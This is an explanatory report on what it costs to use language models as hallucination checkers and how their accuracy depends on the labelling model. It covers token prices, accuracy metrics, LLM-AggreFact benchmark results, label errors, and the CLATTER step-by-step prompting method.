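# The cost of accurate hallucination checking with language models, and its dependence on the labelling model

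## What a hallucination check does and what it costs

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. This procedure does not guarantee truth, and the models regularly produce hallucinations, which are statements that are false or have no basis in the documents they summarise. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent output that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". They add that the errors of early language models were often obvious nonsense. A modern model's errors look like the rest of its prose, so readers have to compare the text with evidence to find them.

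People can check text for hallucinations, but they are slow. A common automatic method uses another strong language model to read the text and label its statements one at a time. This second model has to run for every answer, often many times, so checking an answer can cost more than generating it. That cost, and any accuracy lost by using a cheaper model, determine whether a developer can check every answer or only a few.

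### Unfaithful and false

A faithfulness hallucination is a claim that the supplied source document does not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the agency approved it in 2019. A factual hallucination is a claim that is false about the world, even if a source supports it. For example, a model might answer that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah, when it is Riyadh.

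An output can have one of these faults without the other. In another of Alansari and Luqman's examples, a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model names the right author but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may well be true, but a strict check against the reference text rejects it because it isn't in that text. Conversely, a summary can be faithful to its source but false if it repeats a mistake in the source.

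Researchers have not agreed on terms. Alansari and Luqman also count a model ignoring an instruction or contradicting its own reasoning as a faithfulness hallucination. Checkers, which are systems that mark the hallucinated parts of a text, usually test only whether a source supports a claim. A claim here is any statement that can be judged supported or unsupported, in practice a sentence or a smaller fact within one.

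### A question about entailment

Logicians and linguists call that narrower relation entailment. A text entails a claim if the truth of the text would make the claim true. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucination detection as a test of entailment, with the source as the premise and the model's claim as the hypothesis. The checker decides whether the source entails the claim, contradicts it, or leaves it open, which the literature calls neutral. A yes-or-no check puts contradicted and neutral claims into a single class, "not supported".

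Every check has three parts: a document, a claim and a label. Under the test in *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a claim is labelled faithful if a generic reader would agree that it is true according to the document. With the vaccine article as the document, "the agency rejected the vaccine" fails because the article contradicts it. "The agency approved the vaccine by a unanimous vote" also fails if the article does not mention a vote.

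The same question can be used to check for factual hallucinations, but the checker must first search for evidence. It then tests the claim against the documents it finds. *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of small checkers, counts a claim as supported if at least one document supports it. This rule is convenient, but it makes the verdict depend on the quality of the documents. If one page supports a claim and a better page contradicts it, the claim still passes.

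### A score or a written verdict

One way to get a label is to train a classifier that takes the document and the claim and returns a score, typically between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold to turn the score into a decision. The *MiniCheck* classifiers label a claim "supported" when the score exceeds 0.5. Raising the threshold catches more hallucinations but also rejects more claims that the document supports. The classifier gives no reasons, so a user who sees a low score for a long sentence cannot tell which part is wrong.

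The other way is generative labelling, in which a language model produces the label by writing text. It may split the claim into smaller facts, quote the relevant passage for each, and then write "supported" or "not supported". The labelling model is the model that decides the label, either during the check or beforehand, to make training data for a smaller checker. Si and colleagues describe a classifier as estimating P(label | document, claim), the probability of each label given the document and the claim, whereas their checker models P(explanation, label | document, claim), so it outputs an explanation as well as a label.

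Writing intermediate text before giving a label could help a model because a single sentence can contain several facts, and the evidence for one fact can be spread over several sentences of the source. *MiniCheck* illustrates this with a conversation about what airlines can control. One speaker mentions the airlines' view that weather and labour problems are both beyond their control, and another accepts this for weather but not for labour. A summary stating that experts disagree with the airlines about both is half wrong, but a checker has to combine the two remarks to see this. Intermediate text lets a model do so step by step. Whether this raises accuracy depends on the model, but it always adds work. Si and colleagues concede that their checker has more overhead than models of the same size that return only a label.

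Reasoning models write the most text. They are language models trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They do this on any hard task, so a developer who uses one as a labelling model gets generative labelling with a great deal of extra text, most of it hidden.

### Tokens, prices and waiting time

Providers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that Anthropic's *Pricing* puts at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Input tokens make up the instructions, source document and claim that the model reads, and output tokens make up the text it writes. In November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, a much smaller model, cost a hundredth as much, at 10 cents and 50 cents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of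 $8 and $40 for the company's strongest generally available model. All three models charge five times as much for output as for input, so a checker that writes a lot adds considerably to the cost even when the documents are long.

A reasoning model generates its hidden steps token by token, as it does the visible answer, and the provider charges the same output rate for both. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per request. In the guide's sample bill, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer pays for about seven tokens for each visible one. Google likewise lists its output price as "including thinking tokens". Developers can reduce the reasoning effort on many models, which lowers the cost but may make the answer worse.

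Cost is separate from latency, the time that passes before the verdict arrives. Long outputs raise both, because a model writes its tokens one after another. Twenty checks cost twenty times as much as one, but if they run in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest. Providers also charge more for faster responses and less for delayed ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster for double the price, and Anthropic gives a 50% discount on batch work, for which the customer accepts a delay. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at half price in batches and double price in fast mode. A company that audits last month's answers can use the batch discount, but a chat service that wants to stop a false claim before the user reads it cannot. Some checkers that the service could afford may also be too slow for it.

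### The cost of one response

These quantities combine into a formula for the cost of checking one response:

cost per response = claims × sources per claim × calls per check × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

A "call" is one request to the labelling model. The simplest design uses one call per check. Developers use more if they query the model several times and take a vote, or if they use separate calls to find the evidence and to judge it.

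Checking an answer with 10 claims against 2 sources per claim takes 20 calls, if each call checks one claim against one source. In this example, each call has 2,000 input tokens and a written verdict of 200 output tokens. The counts in the example are invented, but the prices are those of GPT-6 Astra. Each call costs 2 cents for input and 1 cent for output, so the whole check costs 20 × $0.03 = $0.60. If the model also reasons for 1,000 hidden tokens before each verdict, output rises to 1,200 tokens, or 6 cents. Each call then costs 8 cents, and the whole check costs $1.60. If the same model wrote the original answer in 300 tokens without hidden reasoning, that output cost 1.5 cents, so checking the answer with hidden reasoning costs about 100 times as much as writing it.

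The number of checks can easily be larger than in this example, which would raise the cost. Splitting sentences into single facts multiplied the number of checks by two to four in the datasets that *MiniCheck* covers, and a short biography can need well over a hundred. But the example overstates the cost of input by charging full price each time the same sources are sent. Providers offer prompt caching, which lets customers store repeated input and reuse it at a discount. On GPT-6 Astra, a stored token costs 25% more than usual the first time and a tenth of the usual price afterwards. If the two invented sources serve all ten claims and make up nearly all the input, caching cuts the bill for short verdicts from 60 cents to about 29. With hidden reasoning, the bill falls only from $1.60 to about $1.29, because caching doesn't reduce the cost of output.

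A developer can also reduce one factor by increasing another. For example, putting both sources into one call halves the number of calls but doubles the input per call. If the reasoning model above generates no more reasoning for two sources than for one, the check costs $1.00 instead of $1.60. The formula does not account for any change in label quality.

Token prices leave out two expenses. The first is search, for checkers that look for their own evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per thousand searches, and the results are also billed as input tokens. The second is computing time, for small checkers that run on the developer's own machines and so have no token price. *MiniCheck* and *FaithLens* both estimate this cost from running time, at 80 cents per hour on a graphics processor, the chip that does the computing. These estimates assume that the processor is kept busy, which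 may not be true for a service with little traffic.

### How to read an accuracy score

Whether a more expensive check is worth its price depends on how many more errors it catches, which researchers measure in several ways. Suppose, again with invented counts, that a checker goes through 1,000 claims, 100 of which human annotators have found to be hallucinated.

| | Checker flags the claim | Checker passes the claim | Total |
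|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Supported claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Recall is the share of hallucinations that the checker flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Neither number means much alone. A checker that flags everything has perfect recall, and a modest false positive rate can still produce many false alarms when most claims are correct. In the table, 90 of the 170 flags are mistakes.

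Plain accuracy, the measure that Eliav and colleagues report, is the share of all labels that are right. The checker labels 890 of 1,000 claims correctly, or 89%. A useless checker that never flagged anything would score higher, at 90%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of hallucinated claims that the checker flags and the share of supported claims that it passes. The checker then scores (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%, while the one that never flags anything scores 50%.

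Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of the two classes. The F1 score of a class combines recall with precision, the share of the checker's verdicts for that class that are right. It is calculated as F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of claims the checker correctly puts in the class, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it misses. F1 is 160 / 270, or 59%, for the hallucinated class and 1,620 / 1,730, or 94%, for the supported class, so macro-F1 is 76.5%.

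For checkers that return a score, AUC (the area under the curve) summarises how recall and the false positive rate change together as the threshold moves across its whole range. It equals the probability that the checker scores a randomly chosen hallucinated claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUC shows that a good threshold exists, but the developer still has to find it.

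The same checker on the same claims therefore scores 89% on accuracy, 85% on balanced accuracy and 76.5% on macro-F1. Macro-F1 also depends on the share of claims that are hallucinated. If half of the 1,000 claims were hallucinated and the checker kept the same recall and false positive rate, its macro-F1 would rise to 85%, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 85%.

Published scores also depend on the metric and datasets used. AlignScore, a small classifier that many studies use for comparison, averages 70.4 in *MiniCheck* and 75.6 in *FaithLens*. *MiniCheck* reports balanced accuracy over ten datasets, while *FaithLens* reports macro-F1 over twelve that other researchers had cleaned of doubtful labels. The five-point gap doesn't show whether AlignScore got better, and a gap of that size between two checkers scored in different papers would be no more informative.

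## How accuracy changes with the labelling model: results on LLM-AggreFact

Researchers can measure how much accuracy depends on the labelling model by giving several models the same documents and claims and comparing their verdicts with human labels. A common test set is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced in 2024. It pools ten datasets in which human annotators judged whether a document supports a claim. Four contain summaries of news articles, interviews and meetings. Most of the others contain answers from AI search engines and chatbots, or steps in a model's reasoning. One contains sentences that people wrote for Wikipedia and the sources they cited. Language models wrote all the other claims, and nobody planted errors in them, so the mistakes are ones that models make in normal use.

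The test set has the same roughly 13,000 document-claim pairs for every labelling model, so differences in score come from the model.

### Scores and prices in 2024

The first tests used models that are now obsolete and gave each one the same instructions, with no worked examples. The table gives balanced accuracy for six of the eight models and the price of running the whole test set, from which a price per check can be calculated.

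| Labelling model | Balanced accuracy | Cost of 13,000 checks | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 66.2 | $5.24 | 0.04 cents |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 | $4.75 | 0.04 cents |
| Claude 2.1 | 70.7 | $89.90 | 0.69 cents |
| Mistral-Large | 73.4 | $90.20 | 0.69 cents |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | $165 | 1.27 cents |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | $107 | 0.82 cents |

GPT-4 cost more than 20 times as much as GPT-3.5 and scored 5.7 points higher. Its score was still only halfway between 50, the score for guessing, and a perfect 100. Claude 3 Opus cost 50% more than GPT-4 but scored slightly lower.

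Scores vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 scored 87.8 on Reveal, which contains reasoning steps, but only 59.2 on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions from specialists in 32 fields. All eight models scored between 56 and 60 on ExpertQA, not much better than chance. Since models of such different ability did about equally badly, the problem may lie in the claims or the human labels.

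### Wrong and debatable labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined the labels. They took claims from LLM-AggreFact, which had grown to eleven datasets, and from three other collections: SciFact, which tests scientific claims against abstracts; HoVer, whose claims need evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles; and CoverBench, which includes tables and financial data. They first used a language model to remove claims that nobody could verify as written, about 42% of the examples. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", where the reader cannot tell what "this" is. They then balanced the supported and unsupported claims, which left 1,749.

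Four strong language models labelled all of these. When at least one model contradicted the human label, three automatic judges assessed whether its reasoning was complete, coherent and faithful to the document. The reasoning passed all three judges for 344 claims. Two people then examined each of these claims, taking about four minutes per claim. They found that the original label was wrong for 117 claims (6.7% of all the claims labelled) and debatable for 159 (9.1%). The models were clearly wrong on only 68.

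Seo and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to the full datasets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the sample. No one inspected the other 1,405 claims, so the sample may contain more bad labels than they found. Their results help explain the scores on ExpertQA, which had the highest share of ambiguous claims of any dataset, at 14 out of 100. In a separate trial, the filter rejected 63 of 100 random ExpertQA claims as unverifiable. On the cleaned ExpertQA claims, GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 78.8. This metric differs from the one used for the 2024 models, but those models probably did badly on ExpertQA largely because of problems with the claims.

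A claim can be ambiguous because the document is incomplete, the wording has two readings, or the reader needs outside knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the last kind. A news article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus "collected his sixth" green jacket in 1986, and a summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Only a reader who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket would call the claim supported. Ding and colleagues annotated 2,044 sentences from summaries, many of them by recent models, and found that about 9% needed outside knowledge of this sort.

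On an ambiguous claim, a labelling model gains a point if it happens to share the annotators' convention and loses one if it does not, and neither result is evidence of ability. In the sample from Seo and colleagues, two of the best models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of the clear claims but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. With one claim in eleven ambiguous, conventions alone could separate two equally good labelling models by several points, but not by 20.

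Small gaps between models changed when Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had ranked second of nine models with a macro-F1 of 73.4, just ahead of o1 at 72.7. Afterwards it ranked fifth with 81.2, while o1 scored 85.4.

However, the corrections may favour large language models. The annotators reviewed only claims on which at least one of four large models disagreed with the human label, so every correction moved a label towards a large model's verdict. If all four models agreed with a wrong label, it stayed. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other large models could well judge claims in similar ways. Some of the rise in scores after cleaning is therefore due to how the claims were chosen for review.

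### Later models

Si and colleagues report macro-F1 for a newer set of labelling models on LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets and HoVer, and say they used the cleaned labels. The table shows the recent commercial models they ran themselves, with the cost of about 1,200 checks.

| Labelling model | Macro-F1 | Cost of 1,200 checks | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 76.8 | $0.80 | 0.07 cents |
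| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 | 0.73 cents |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $11.40 | 0.95 cents |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 84.4 | $1.20 | 0.10 cents |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 | 1.28 cents |

GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of these, at nearly 1.3 cents per check. At one call per claim, checking an answer with ten claims would cost about 13 cents, and checking a million such answers about $127,500. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning would check the same million answers for $10,000. It scored 1.7 points lower than GPT-5.2, a gap small enough for ambiguous labels to affect, and was cheaper and more accurate than GPT-4.1. The most expensive model that Si and colleagues list is o1, at $140.60 for the 1,200 checks, or almost 12 cents each.

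Developers therefore cannot infer a labeller's accuracy from its price. They can still pay for more accuracy from the same model. For example, using reasoning raised DeepSeek's score by 7.6 points and its cost by half.

GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) tested one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the related task of grading assistants' responses against a list of criteria. The model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88.9% of pass-or-fail verdicts, while pairs of annotators agreed on 86.3% on average. Once a model matches people about as well as they match each other, human labels of this quality can no longer show whether its successor is better. The same limit may apply to LLM-AggreFact, where even a perfect labeller would lose points on wrong or debatable labels.

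### Model size

Models with more parameters, the values that training adjusts, generally cost more to run, so it matters whether they label better. In the results from Si and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.1 improves steadily with size, scoring 56.3 with 8 billion parameters, 70.1 with 70 billion and 75.8 with 405 billion. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 stays about the same, scoring 73.3 with 3 billion, 73.9 with 7 billion and 73.1 with 32 billion. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 is a better labeller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

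The Qwen result is less certain than it appears. Si and colleagues copied the scores of some older models from Seo and colleagues, who give scores for both the original and the cleaned labels. In the next table, the first column of scores is from Si and colleagues and covers twelve datasets. The other two are from Seo and colleagues and cover the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact.

| Labelling model | Reported as cleaned | Original labels | Cleaned labels |
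|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 56.3 | 57.6 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 75.8 | 76.1 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.1 | 74.1 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 76.8 | 85.0 |
| o1 | 76.8 | 77.3 | 85.4 |

The scores in the first column are all within about a point of the scores on the original labels and well below those on the cleaned labels. The extra dataset, HoVer, contributes too little to the average to explain this. The copied scores seem to have come from the original labels. If Si and colleagues scored the smaller Qwen models on cleaned labels, the flat line is an artefact, and the true scores rise from about 73 to 82.

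The same doubt affects comparisons between model generations. GPT-5.2 leads GPT-4o by ten points in the results from Si and colleagues. That lead is real if both models were scored on the original labels, but it shrinks to about one point if only GPT-5.2 was scored on cleaned labels. Comparisons among the models that Si and colleagues ran themselves do not have this problem.

Other results also suggest that larger models are not always better labellers. On the cleaned LLM-AggreFact labels, where Seo and colleagues ran every model with the same instructions, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 81.8 and Llama-3.3 with 70 billion scored 77.7. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 73.1, against 68.5 for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. Size does help within the Llama family, though, where the 405-billion model scores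 about 20 points higher than the 8-billion model whichever labels one uses.

### What better labelling models do

Besides finding and combining the relevant passages, a labelling model has to compare them with every part of the claim. The article about Nicklaus, for example, reports that another golfer, Camilo Villegas, hit two of the five holes-in-one made that day, and that the total of five equalled a record from 2002. One summary stated that Villegas tied the record by scoring two. Almost everything in that sentence is in the article, but the record was for the day's total, not for his two. A model that only matches words and phrases will accept the claim.

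Most of the 68 clear model errors that Seo and colleagues found were failures of close reading. The model missed a detail of the claim in 47% of them and misread the evidence in 37%. The rest were overgeneralisations and mistakes with numbers. These errors came from strong models, so capable labellers also fail at close reading, though less often.

How much a stronger model helps depends on the material. On SciFact, where the source is the abstract of a scientific paper, Llama-3.1 scored 86.0 with 8 billion parameters and 93.2 with 405 billion, a gap of 7 points. The gap was 10 points on HoVer, whose claims need evidence from several articles, 17 on CoverBench, and 20 on LLM-AggreFact. The choice of model therefore seems to matter at least as much for finding small discrepancies in ordinary summaries and answers as for following long chains of inference.

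Ding and colleagues compared the recall of general-purpose models on their annotated summaries. They left out the ambiguous sentences, so differences in convention should explain little of the result. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Labelling model | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 0.5% | 60.4 |
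| Qwen3 235B | 39.0% | 2.0% | 68.5 |
| QwQ 32B | 48.0% | 1.8% | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.7% | 6.1% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 6.0% | 82.5 |

DeepSeek-V3 almost never flagged a faithful sentence, but it missed nearly four out of five hallucinations. GPT-5 found more than three times as many and still missed 29%. GPT-5 may have had a slight advantage because it was one of five models that helped the annotators look for errors in their labels, but that could hardly explain a 50-point difference in recall.

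Models' scores differ partly because some models are stricter than others, and a developer can change strictness cheaply. Seo and colleagues raised the scores of all but one of the twelve general-purpose models by adding nine worked examples to the instructions. On all the cleaned claims, GPT-4o went from 83.3 to 87.3 and Llama-3.1 8B from 67.2 to 73.9. Even with the examples, Llama scored well below GPT-4o without them, so examples can't replace a capable model. The examples also made GPT-4o stricter, reducing the share of claims with incomplete or indirect evidence that it labelled as supported from 83% to 67%. Prompt caching keeps the cost of repeating the examples low.

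### Checking without a source

In all these tests, the labelling model was given the document. Without one, it has to recall the right answer or work it out. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) tested this on real conversations. Its benchmark, AuthenHallu, contains 800 pairs of questions and replies from chats that people had with 25 language models between April and August 2023. Human annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the replies, or 31.4%. The definition is broad enough to include replies that conflict with the user's request, for example by not answering the question. These make up 85 of the 251, and another 157 conflict with facts.

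In one chat, a user asked whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy it gains when lifted to that height. The model said no, although it gave the same formula for both energies. To see that the answer is wrong, a labeller needs to know some physics or at least compare the formulas carefully.

Six open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, labelled the replies. The best was Qwen-3-32B, with an F1 score of 63.9 for the hallucinated class. Its recall and precision imply that it found about 162 of the 251 hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 94 of the 549 sound replies. Llama-3.3, the largest model, scored 50.8, only 3 points above the 47.8 that a checker would score by flagging every reply. Mistral-7B, the weakest, scored 38.5, which is below that baseline.

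These scores cover only one class, so they are not comparable with the macro-F1 figures on LLM-AggreFact. The task is also hard for people. The annotators' labels matched each other with an average F1 of 73.8, which suggests that no labeller could score close to 100. Ren and colleagues did not test a leading commercial model, which would probably do better because it has more knowledge. Their result does show that, in 2025, a model that people could run cheaply on their own machines was not a reliable judge of open conversation.

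Lack of knowledge also biases a judge model's errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites earlier work which found that judge models without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers. This is probably because a judge doesn't detect mistakes it would have made itself. Giving the judge a reference answer helps, but the judge then tends to mark down correct answers that the reference omits.

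Judging is much easier with a complete and correct reference. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), judge models graded answers to a graduate economics exam using the verified answer and a worked solution, so they didn't have to solve the problems themselves. Two different judges agreed on 97.6% of 2,634 responses, although this doesn't measure accuracy, since both could make the same mistake.

Evidence from the web can improve accuracy somewhat. When Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to web pages, the share of its flags that were right rose from 69.8% to 75.0%, and its recall rose from 71% to 72%. The annotators had collected these pages while labelling the same sentences, so an ordinary search would probably help less.

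### From one claim to a whole answer

Most answers contain many claims, so even a labeller that scores 86 per claim will often mislabel part of an answer. If a labeller is right about each claim with probability p, and its errors are independent, it labels all n claims in an answer correctly with probability pⁿ. With macro-F1 as a rough stand-in for accuracy, GPT-5.2 is about 86% accurate and DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning is about 76% accurate. For answers with ten claims, GPT-5.2 would therefore get every label right in about 22% of answers (0.86¹⁰), and DeepSeek-V3.2 in about 6% (0.76¹⁰). A labeller would need to be about 99% accurate per claim to get every label right in 90% of such answers.

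Errors within an answer are unlikely to be independent. The claims share a subject and often a source, so a labeller that misunderstands the source may get several wrong at once. The mistakes are then concentrated in fewer answers, so more answers are labelled perfectly. If a labeller that is 86% accurate got either all the claims in an answer right or all of them wrong, it would label 86% of answers perfectly. The true share should be between 22% and 86%.

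Shared errors also make it harder to improve accuracy by paying for more calls. Ren and colleagues combined the votes of three models, and the best combination reached an F1 of 62.7, slightly below Qwen-3-32B alone. The models often made the same mistakes, so voting reinforced them. In *One Assistant, Many Memories*, every error GPT-5.6 Sol made on penalty criteria was too harsh. Asking a labeller with a consistent bias like this again will mostly reproduce the bias.

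False positives add up in the same way for a service that warns users about suspect answers. GPT-5 flagged 6% of the faithful sentences in the test by Ding and colleagues. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one sentence in 46% of ten-sentence answers that contain no hallucinations. DeepSeek-V3, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, would do so in only 5%, but it would flag nothing in about four out of five answers with one hallucinated sentence.

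## CLATTER: what step-by-step reasoning adds and what it costs

Repeating a check does little good when the labelling model makes the same mistake each time. A developer can instead pay for more reasoning within a single check. CLATTER (Claim Localization and Attribution for Entailment Reasoning), which Eliav and colleagues introduced in June 2025, is a set of written instructions that tell a labelling model to carry out the check in a fixed order. It needs no training, so a developer can add it to the prompt of any language model.

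Earlier checkers that split claims into facts usually used a separate model or request for each stage. CLATTER puts all the stages into one request, so the model reads the source only once.

### One claim, three steps

The model starts with decomposition, splitting the claim into sub-claims, smaller statements that the source can confirm or refute one by one. Together the sub-claims should mean the same as the original claim. Eliav and colleagues give the example of a claim that names two circumstances in which charity can be wrong. The model splits it into these sub-claims: charity can be wrong when people do it with the wrong intentions, and charity can be wrong when it perpetuates dependency.

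The next step is evidence attribution. For each sub-claim, the model looks for a passage in the source that supports or refutes it, and quotes what it finds. It then labels the sub-claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral. In the charity example, the model finds a passage that supports the sub-claim about dependency, so it labels that sub-claim entailed. It finds nothing about intentions, so it labels the other sub-claim neutral.

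The last step is aggregation, which follows a strict rule. If the sub-claims have the labels y₁ to yₙ, then:

claim is supported if y₁ = y₂ = … = yₙ = entailed; otherwise it is not supported

One neutral sub-claim is enough to reject the claim about charity. A model that judged the claim as a whole might have accepted it because half of it matches the source.

### Results for eight models

Eliav and colleagues tested CLATTER on 1,500 claims, 500 from each of three datasets in LLM-AggreFact. ClaimVerify contains sentences from AI search engines, LFQA contains long answers to questions, and TofuEval contains summaries of interviews. The source supported exactly half of the claims in each sample, so plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

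With the baseline prompt, models judged whether the document supported the claim, with no explanation of how to decide. The standard models were told to think step by step, and the reasoning models do so anyway. The experiment compares guided with unguided reasoning, and does not show what a model would score without reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over the three datasets, and the change on TofuEval alone.

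| Labelling model | Type | Baseline | CLATTER | Change | Change on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | Standard | 76.4 | 75.6 | −0.8 | −7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Standard | 75.0 | 78.2 | +3.2 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Standard | 76.0 | 78.3 | +2.3 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Standard | 74.9 | 77.9 | +3.0 | −0.4 |
| QwQ 32B | Reasoning | 72.5 | 78.2 | +5.7 | +9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 73.8 | 79.0 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
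| o4-mini | Reasoning | 79.7 | 82.9 | +3.1 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 79.2 | 80.2 | +1.0 | +2.0 |

The reasoning models gained 3.76 points on average, about twice the standard models' gain of 1.93. Eliav and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason are better at following structured instructions.

However, the reasoning models' larger gain comes entirely from TofuEval. On the other two datasets, the standard models gained about 4 points and the reasoning models about 3. All four standard models got worse on TofuEval, but three lost a point or less, at most five claims out of 500. Without CLATTER, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 scored 70 and 71 there, while every standard model scored at least 77. CLATTER raised QwQ to 80 and DeepSeek-R1 to 77, roughly what the standard models scored without it. Part of the reasoning models' gain therefore came from correcting their poor unguided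 reasoning.

A model needs some ability to carry out instructions like these. Eliav and colleagues also tried another procedure in which the model writes questions about the claim, answers them once from the claim and once from the source, and compares the answers. With it, the reasoning models improved from 76.3 to 78.3 on average, about half their gain from CLATTER. GPT-4o-mini, a small standard model, fell from 76.0 to 68.6.

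The reasoning models that were already accurate gained least. CLATTER added more than 5 points to QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 but only 1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these and may gain even less.

### Which steps help

Eliav and colleagues added the steps one at a time to separate their effects, and ran all eight models on 100 claims from each dataset. The table's averages for the two types of model are calculated from the individual models' published scores.

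| Instructions | Standard models | Reasoning models | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.8 | 74.5 | 74.1 |
| Decomposition | 71.3 | 75.3 | 73.3 |
| Decomposition and three-way label | 73.6 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| All steps, including evidence attribution | 76.0 | 76.8 | 76.4 |

Decomposition alone lowered the standard models' scores by 2.4 points and raised the reasoning models' scores by less than 1. The three-way label then added 1.7 points across all eight models, and evidence attribution added 1.5. Eliav and colleagues credit attribution with a gain of 2.29 points, but that is the difference between the full instructions and the baseline, so it includes the effect of the three-way label. Nobody tested attribution without the other steps.

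The three-way label helps even though neutral and contradicted sub-claims lead to the same verdict. Eliav and colleagues suggest this is because a model has to examine the source more closely to tell the two apart. For example, to call a sub-claim contradicted, the model needs to find the passage that refutes it.

In this smaller test, the full instructions helped standard and reasoning models by about 2.3 points each, which is another reason to doubt that reasoning models benefit twice as much. But each model's score on each dataset is based on only 100 claims, so the test is too small to establish differences of a point or two.

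Two authors also read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ produced for 40 claims. (OpenAI and Google do not reveal the full reasoning of the other two models.) They counted an attribution as correct if the model found a passage that justified the label, or rightly found that there was none.

| | DeepSeek-R1, baseline | DeepSeek-R1, CLATTER | QwQ, baseline | QwQ, CLATTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
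| Sub-claims per claim | 1.55 | 2.97 | 1.67 | 2.95 |
| Correct attribution | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Correct sub-claim labels | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Attribution improved far more than the labels did. A missing attribution counted as an error, so some of the improvement may come from the models quoting evidence they had previously used without quoting it. The labels matter more for accuracy, and they improved by 5 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 9 for QwQ. Both models always combined their sub-claim labels correctly, with or without CLATTER, so the aggregation step corrected no errors in this sample.

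The models also split claims less finely than they could have. A prompt written only for decomposition produced about 4.5 sub-claims per claim, compared with 3 under CLATTER.

Splitting a claim can hide an error. Eliav and colleagues describe a source that mentions two women called Ann Jansson, one a former footballer and the other a race walker who won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. A claim that the footballer won the medal is wrong, but its parts, "Ann Jansson is a former footballer" and "Ann Jansson won a medal", both pass if the checker tests them separately. CLATTER therefore also instructs the model to test combinations of sub-claims. In the claims that Eliav and colleagues read, the models did so but never found a contradiction that way. Such mistakes are probably rare, but a developer would pay for the extra text on every claim.

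### Splitting claims into separate requests

Two other experiments tested the more expensive form of decomposition, which uses one request per fact. *MiniCheck* split each claim into facts and had GPT-4 check each fact against the document. Balanced accuracy rose from 75.3 to 75.6, while the cost of the whole test set rose from $107 to $212. On 13,000 claims, a gain of 0.3 points is about 40 more correct labels, and each of them cost roughly $2.70. For seven small checkers, the effect of decomposition ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.3.

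Si and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, using GPT-4.1 to split the claims. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 86.1 to 85.9, and none of the other four commercial models gained more than half a point. With two to four times as many checks, using GPT-5.2 on 1,200 claims would cost between $31 and $61 instead of $15.30.

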